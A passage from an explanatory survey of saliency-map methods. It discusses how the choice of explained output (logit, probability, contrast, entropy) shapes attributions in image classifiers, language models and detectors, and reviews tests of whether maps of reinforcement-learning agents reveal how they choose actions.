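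Wang and Wang repeated this kind of test on five image collections, using pictures in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated it on the bird photographs with their own code. The table gives the average probability of the second class relative to the top two, after blurring everything except the pixels that a GradCAM map marks for or against that class:

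| Study | Unaltered image | "For" pixels, ordinary | "For" pixels, contrastive | "Against" pixels, ordinary | "Against" pixels, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the pixels against the class should lower its probability. With the ordinary maps, it went up in both studies.

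As Eriksson and colleagues point out, this result is unsurprising, because the test measures probabilities and the contrastive map explains a probability. Another experiment shows the dependence on the target more clearly by changing every pixel slightly in the direction given by a gradient map. Contrastive gradients raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while ordinary gradients raised the class's logit. Each map was better at changing the output it explained, much as Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA each did better on their own kind of target in the Atari games.

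The contrast also fades when one class dominates. In pictures where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the pixels in favor of the top class gave nearly the same result with both maps (0.981 and 0.979). Eriksson and colleagues explain that the other classes then all have similarly low probabilities, so their maps largely cancel. Gupta and Arora also tried gradients of the softmax outputs and found that these didn't work well. This might be the reason, but they give no details.

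Simpler contrasts correspond to targets that one could use for agents. Subtracting the average map of the other classes is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to explaining the advantage. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map explains the margin over the best alternative. Wang and Wang found that subtracting the average made almost no difference with 200 bird species, because the other species' maps mostly canceled out. In a Q-network, the actions' values tend to rise and fall together, so their average doesn't cancel and subtracting it can change the map a lot. The strongest-rival contrast is limited in a different way, because the maps of the two most likely species are exact opposites and neither shows anything about the third.

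Contrasts can separate classes even for methods whose ordinary maps barely depend on the class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that plain LRP gave nearly the same map for a zebra and an elephant in the same picture. The paper's contrastive version of LRP marked only the animal whose class was being explained.

### Why this word and not that one?

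A language model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands of possibilities. Earlier words affect this choice through both grammar and meaning, and an ordinary saliency map combines these effects. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) instead explain why a model predicts one token rather than a specific alternative.

One of their methods is perturbation-based. It erases one input word at a time and subtracts the fall in the alternative's output from the fall in the predicted token's output:

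S = [q(t, x) − q(t, x′)] − [q(f, x) − q(f, x′)]

Here t is the predicted token, f is the alternative, and x′ is the input without the word. SARFA also contrasts outputs, but it compares one action with all the alternatives together.

Their main example is the input "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". The following numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Yin and Neubig describe:

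| Erased word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking", not "crying" | "Barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary map gives "from" the highest score because it takes a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain the choice between "barking", "crying" and "walking". "Dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", and "stop" makes it more likely than "walking", since people more often want barking to stop.

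To test the maps, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps generally ranked the decisive word higher than ordinary maps did, for both GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo. The improvement tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the word being predicted. However, these results show that the maps agree with the rules of grammar, and a model might choose the right word for another reason.

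Their second test is closer to measuring faithfulness, because people had to predict what the model would do. Ten graduate students in machine learning chose between two next words and gave 4,000 answers in total. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without a map, 63.1 percent with ordinary erasure maps and 64.6 percent with contrastive ones. The improvement is small, although the students called contrastive explanations useful much more often than ordinary ones (64.9 percent against 46.5). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than guessing, even with contrastive maps.

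### Comparing targets in newer language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the target can change which words a map ranks highest. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used Integrated Gradients to explain a language model's answers to 120 questions. The rankings of the words in the prompt had these correlations:

| Targets compared | Rank correlation |
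|---|---|
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 |
| Probability and log-probability | 0.47 |

The last number is surprising because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, so erasing one word at a time would give the same ranking for both. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. The logarithm gives more weight to the parts of the path where the probability is low, so the averages can rank the words differently.

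Explaining a language model's output also requires choosing which inputs can receive a score, because each generated word becomes an input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map for "noir" mostly highlights the French words before it, which help predict what kind of word comes next. If only the English words can receive scores, the map highlights "black". Both maps are correct, but someone who saw only the first might wrongly conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered.

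Raw logits cause another problem for methods that divide the logit itself among the inputs. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, note that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. In GPT-2, the raw logit of the predicted token can be around −100, which distorts maps whose scores have to add up to that number. Chen et al. first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. A fixed constant would cancel in a map that measures the change in a logit.

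*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares targets for finding the important parts inside a language model, rather than the important words in its input. The difference between two tokens' logits generally worked better than the usual loss or a score based on accuracy. But the standard evaluation for this task also uses logit differences, which gives this target an advantage.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares methods using different targets, the next word's raw logit for three gradient-based methods and its probability for erasure. If erasure performs differently from the others, readers can't tell whether the method or the target is responsible.

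### When uncertainty is the target

Some methods measure entropy, unlike Noise Sensitivity, which Huber and colleagues only describe in terms of entropy. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use entropy as the quantity to divide among the inputs. For each group of inputs, they calculate the average entropy of the model's predictions when only those inputs keep their actual values. An input's Shapley value is how much that input makes the prediction more or less certain than the model's predictions usually are.

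The input that determines a model's uncertainty can be completely different from the one that determines its prediction. Suppose an outcome follows a bell curve with center X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are independent inputs. The best prediction is X, so an ordinary explanation attributes the prediction entirely to X. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so an explanation of the entropy attributes it entirely to Z.

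Watson and colleagues also explained uncertainty in image and text classifiers. In networks that distinguish similar handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced the uncertainty between 4 and 9, while the small lower loop of an 8 increased the uncertainty between 3 and 8. In a film review, the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" made a classifier less sure whether the review was positive. These examples are plausible, but they are only a few cases judged by eye.

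A saliency map based on entropy doesn't explain why an image classifier or language model prefers one answer, because entropy isn't a reliable sign that the preferred output has changed, just as it wasn't for agents.

When a model makes several predictions at once, there is again a choice between treating them separately and pooling them. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such models, for example those that forecast the weather for both noon and 1 p.m. Suppose an input determines whether two fair coins always land the same way or are independent. Each coin has an entropy of 0.69 either way, so the input gets no credit when the coins are explained separately. The pair has an entropy of 0.69 if the coins are linked and 1.39 if they aren't, so the input gets all the credit in a joint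 explanation. Unlike with Noise Sensitivity, pooling is useful here because it captures the dependence between outputs, which no single output contains. However, the joint score doesn't show which part of the forecast is uncertain, so Koenen and colleagues calculate both separate and joint scores.

### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a class for each object and the coordinates of a box around it, so a saliency map can address either why it recognized a person or why it put the left edge of the box where it did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran randomization tests on maps for both kinds of output. They used three detectors and four gradient-based methods: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a version of each that averages over noisy copies of the image.

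They judged the maps by eye on 15 images, with a score that was higher if the map of a fully random network had lost its structure. The results depended more on the detector than on the method:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated Gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Technical details explain part of the difference. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation removes no negative values and works like the plain gradient, which also passed the original test. In Faster R-CNN, random weights left a checkerboard pattern on the maps, which kept their structural similarity high.

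The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured structural similarity only for the class maps, so the results for boxes rest on visual judgment. They also contradict themselves about the test with random weights, writing in their discussion of the results that all the methods pass it and in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 does.

They also randomized the weights in steps of about a quarter of the network, so the test doesn't isolate the final layer. A detector would be well suited to a test of that layer alone if its class and box outputs have separate final layers on top of shared features. Randomizing only the class layer should then change the class map and leave the box map unchanged. If the class map stayed the same, it would not reflect how the detector uses its features to recognize objects.

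### Measuring faithfulness in breast scans

The choice of output also affects the tests that compare maps. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They recorded how the network's confidence fell as they removed the patches that a map marked as important. A lower area under the resulting curve indicates a better map.

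They removed patches in several ways. One was to paint them black. Another was attention masking, which makes the network leave the patches out of its calculations altogether. They also tested versions of the maps that they had averaged over all three classes:

| Map | Black patches, one class | Attention masking, one class | Attention masking, average of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
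| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

With black patches, the maps were hardly better than a random order. With attention masking, the best maps for a single class were far better than random, but averaging over the classes removed much of this advantage. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having information about the class, not from how they calculate importance.

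This comparison has a similar flaw to the one in the Atari study. The averaged maps use the absolute values of the gradients, while the single-class maps keep only positive contributions. The lower scores could therefore come from combining the classes, from the different treatment of signs, or from both.

Poolpol and colleagues also mention the choice between measuring confidence in the predicted class and in the correct one, but they didn't compare the two. The choice could matter a lot here, because the network classified only 57 percent of the 116 test scans correctly, so the two classes differ in about 50 of them. Suppose the network classifies a malignant lesion as benign, and a faithful map shows the evidence for "benign". Removing that evidence lowers the confidence in "benign" but may raise the confidence in "malignant". The map would then score well if the test measured confidence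 in the predicted class and badly if it measured confidence in the correct one.

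## What can saliency maps of agents be trusted to show?

A map that hardly depends on the final layer can still show that an agent uses some part of the screen, but not how the agent uses it to choose an action. Many published interpretations of agents' maps include claims about how agents choose actions, and few researchers have tested those claims.

### Agents with hints at the top of the screen

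Greydanus and colleagues built a case in which they knew in advance what a saliency map should show. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of every frame. They trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames, which an agent could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

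Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level on average. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the agents' Noise Sensitivity maps differed clearly in all three games.

The maps can succeed here without being sensitive to the final layer. An agent that relies on the hint must encode it in its features, so blurring the hint changes them a lot. Training doesn't reward a control agent for encoding random pixels, so the same blur should hardly change its features. Greydanus and colleagues didn't try randomizing the output weights of an agent that relies on hints, but the hints should still stand out on its map, even though the agent would no longer follow them.

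Bright dots on a plain background might affect the features of any network, trained or not. The control agents had the same kind of dots on their screens, so a difference between the maps must come from what the agents had learned.

Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they answered:

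| | Agent with hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students with the right answer rose from 11 to 18. On a second question, about what the agent with hints mainly used, 21 students chose the ball before they saw the maps, and 21 chose the hint pixels afterwards.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* points out that user studies can end up measuring only how convincing the maps look. That is less of a problem in this survey because the students' answers were either right or wrong. However, all the students saw the plain videos first, so some may have improved just from watching the agents twice. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown whether this happened. The survey also covered only one game and one pair of agents.

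### A shortcut that looks like good play

A good player has no use for hint pixels, so any bright spot on them in a saliency map is suspicious. Other shortcuts are harder to detect this way because they involve objects that a good player would also watch.

In Pong, the computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can work out where to put its paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found agents that had learned to do this. The agents scored highly, and their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their actions. But when the researchers hid the opponent without removing it from the game, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The researchers proposed a different kind of agent, which chooses its actions using a list of named objects and relations, so a person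 can delete the opponent's position from the list.

The maps may have been correct. A correct map should mark the opponent's paddle both for an agent that uses the paddle to find the ball and for an agent that watches the opponent to aim past it. As Delfosse and colleagues put it, a map shows that an input is important but not why.

Greydanus and colleagues had already suspected a Pong agent of depending too much on its opponent. Their agent won over 95 percent of its games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and didn't highlight the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this particular opponent. That may be right, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent.

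### Testing claims by changing the game

Such untested conclusions are common. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, in a total of 46 claims. All 46 treated the marked regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 were Greydanus and colleagues' descriptions of strong agents, and none of those eight came with such evidence.

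Some claims were too vague to test. For example, one claim was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects the map marks, what the agent has learned about them, and what behavior results.

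They tested three claims of this form on actor-critic agents, using versions of the games Breakout and Amidar that let them change the state of the game directly. The game then draws the new screen itself, which avoids the blurred patches and gray squares that never occur in play. For each test they made three types of map:

- A Jacobian map, which uses the gradient of the output logits.
- A perturbation map, which is Greydanus and colleagues' method and measures changes in the policy.
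- An object map, which is Iyer and colleagues' method. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes it as measuring changes in Q-values.

The last description refers to Q-values, but these actor-critic agents have none, and the paper doesn't specify what replaced them. It also doesn't specify whether the Jacobian map is computed from one action's logit or from all of them. The experiments therefore can't show whether maps of a single action do better than maps that pool all the actions.

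The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to recognize a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright on the saliency map wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less prominent after a shift in one direction and more prominent after a shift in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The agent therefore doesn't seem to have a general concept of a tunnel, though it could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place. The test measured only the map, and recording where the agent sent the ball would have tested aiming more directly.

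The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to go with a given position. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
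- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright on the maps as before. Changes in reward and changes in brightness had correlations of 0.04 to 0.27 for the object map, 0.26 to 0.29 for the Jacobian map and −0.10 to −0.02 for the perturbation map. (The text calls all but one of the object map's correlations insignificant, but in the table three of the four have p-values below 0.001. They are weak in any case.)

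Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that the maps don't determine the agent's behavior, but the experiment also supports part of the original interpretation. The maps marked the score, and the agent played differently when the score was wrong, so the agent did use it. The maps didn't show that a wrong score misled the agent, because blurring a wrong score may change the outputs just as much as blurring the right one.

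The third claim was that an Amidar agent's map marks enemies when they come close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object map showed a weak relationship for one of the five enemies, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness. For another, the table prints a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, which is inconsistent for 1,000 frames. A correlation of −0.03 would match that p-value. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, all the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.063. So the claim failed, even though it had seemed obvious from watching the maps.

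Three claims about two games are too few to estimate how often such interpretations are wrong, but they support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and to test them by other means.

### Gradient-based maps of agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, are more optimistic. They made gradient-based maps of two Q-networks and two actor-critic agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients gave noisy maps, while Guided Backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable ones. They conclude that the comparison Adebayo and colleagues had made between saliency maps of image classifiers and an edge detector doesn't seem to apply to agents.

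The study didn't randomize any weights, so it didn't directly test whether its saliency maps depend on what the network learned. Its best evidence comes from an agent that stayed at one depth in Seaquest and shot to the left and right. The critic's Guided Backpropagation map strongly marked the fish at that depth and almost none of the others, whereas an edge detector would have outlined them all. The map must therefore reflect something the network had learned. But the network could have learned to ignore the other fish in its early layers, so this result doesn't show that the map depends on the final layer.

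The maps helped Rosynski and colleagues find programming errors. One agent scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a similar agent without errors, so the score alone would not have revealed a problem. Its maps looked normal for the part of the network that computes the advantages but chaotic for the part that computes the state value. The researchers then found two mistakes in how they had connected the value part.

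They had less success explaining individual actions. They expected GradCAM to emphasize the fish that the agent was about to attack or avoid, but found no visible relationship between the maps and the actions. They suggest that averaging may have hidden the differences.

GradCAM probably gives two similar fish similar scores, because it weights whole channels and Rosynski and colleagues mostly applied it to the first convolutional layer. Similar fish produce similar activity in every channel of that layer, so choosing another action changes the weights but can't highlight one fish without the other. A method can therefore depend on the final layer and still be unable to show why the agent went after a particular fish.

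### Tracking attention through training

A more systematic approach is to turn many maps into numbers and use them to predict behavior. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues sum the saliency of the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the results over 50 frames. They call an object's share of the total the agent's attention to it. They repeat this throughout training with the same frames, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights.

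The study compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved much. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which learn Q-values or similar estimates, shifted back to the bricks and ended up giving them about 60 percent of their attention. The agents trained with the two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, ended up giving the bricks about 20 percent.

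This suggested that DQN and QR-DQN agents would have trouble if the bricks looked different. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' color and measured

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

where r is the average reward over ten games. A value of 0 means that the agent plays as well as before, and −1 means that it earns nothing. The DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1 during training, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of them. Ordinary scores gave no warning of this, since QR-DQN had done about as well as A2C and PPO on the original game.

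A further experiment varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25 to about 60 percent, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colors. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the experiment used only three agents per buffer size.

Beylier and colleagues used a modified-propagation method for their main results and repeated them with three others, including an adaptation of Noise Sensitivity. The adaptation scores each region by ½ ‖Δh‖², where Δh is the change in the features, so it doesn't use the final layer. Its maps also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, as the color test confirmed, so this reliance was visible in the agents' features.

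The objects' shares of saliency can leave out most of the map. In a custom version of Pong, all the methods except modified propagation put more than 60 percent of their saliency on the background. Large objects can also receive more saliency because they cover more pixels. Comparing agents on the same frames reduces this problem, because the objects are the same size for every agent. Without the color test, the difference between 60 and 20 percent would have been another untested interpretation.

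### Which questions need the final layer?

Altering a region can't change the agent's action if the features stay the same. If the features do change, an ordinary Noise Sensitivity map of the trained agent shows whether any output changed with them. The map can therefore show that an agent uses hint pixels, or that one agent relies on the bricks more than another, but not that altering those regions would change an agent's action.

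The question of why an agent chose one action over another does need the final layer, because the actions share everything below it. Suppose an agent reads hints with two features, one for "left" and one for "right". The hint for "left" sets the features to (1, 0), and blurring it sets them to (0, 0). With output weights of (5, 0) for left and (0, 5) for right, the agent follows the hint. If one swaps the two rows of weights, the agent does the opposite of what the hint indicates:

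| Final layer | Q-values with the hint | Action | Noise Sensitivity score of the hint | Fall in Q(left) − Q(right) when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (5, 0) | Left | 12.5 | 5 |
| Rows swapped | (0, 5) | Right | 12.5 | −5 |

The Noise Sensitivity map stays the same, as it does after any swap of rows. The difference between the two Q-values distinguishes the agents if the same two actions are compared each time, because its sign shows which action the hint favors. Scoring only the chosen action wouldn't distinguish them, since its Q-value falls by 5 in both cases.

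People who look at maps seem to face a similar limit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that maps helped people learn which image features a classifier was sensitive to, but hardly helped them predict its output for new images. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of an agent in a simple strategy game on 124 people. Only the combination of saliency maps and bars showing which types of reward the agent expected significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation.

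A saliency map of the state value can highlight a feature without showing whether it affects the agent's choice of action. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For one of Rosynski and colleagues' agents, the map highlighted the oxygen gauge when it was empty, but the agent had never learned to surface. To find out whether the gauge had any influence on the choice not to surface, one would need a map of how the gauge changes the value of going up compared with the action the agent took.
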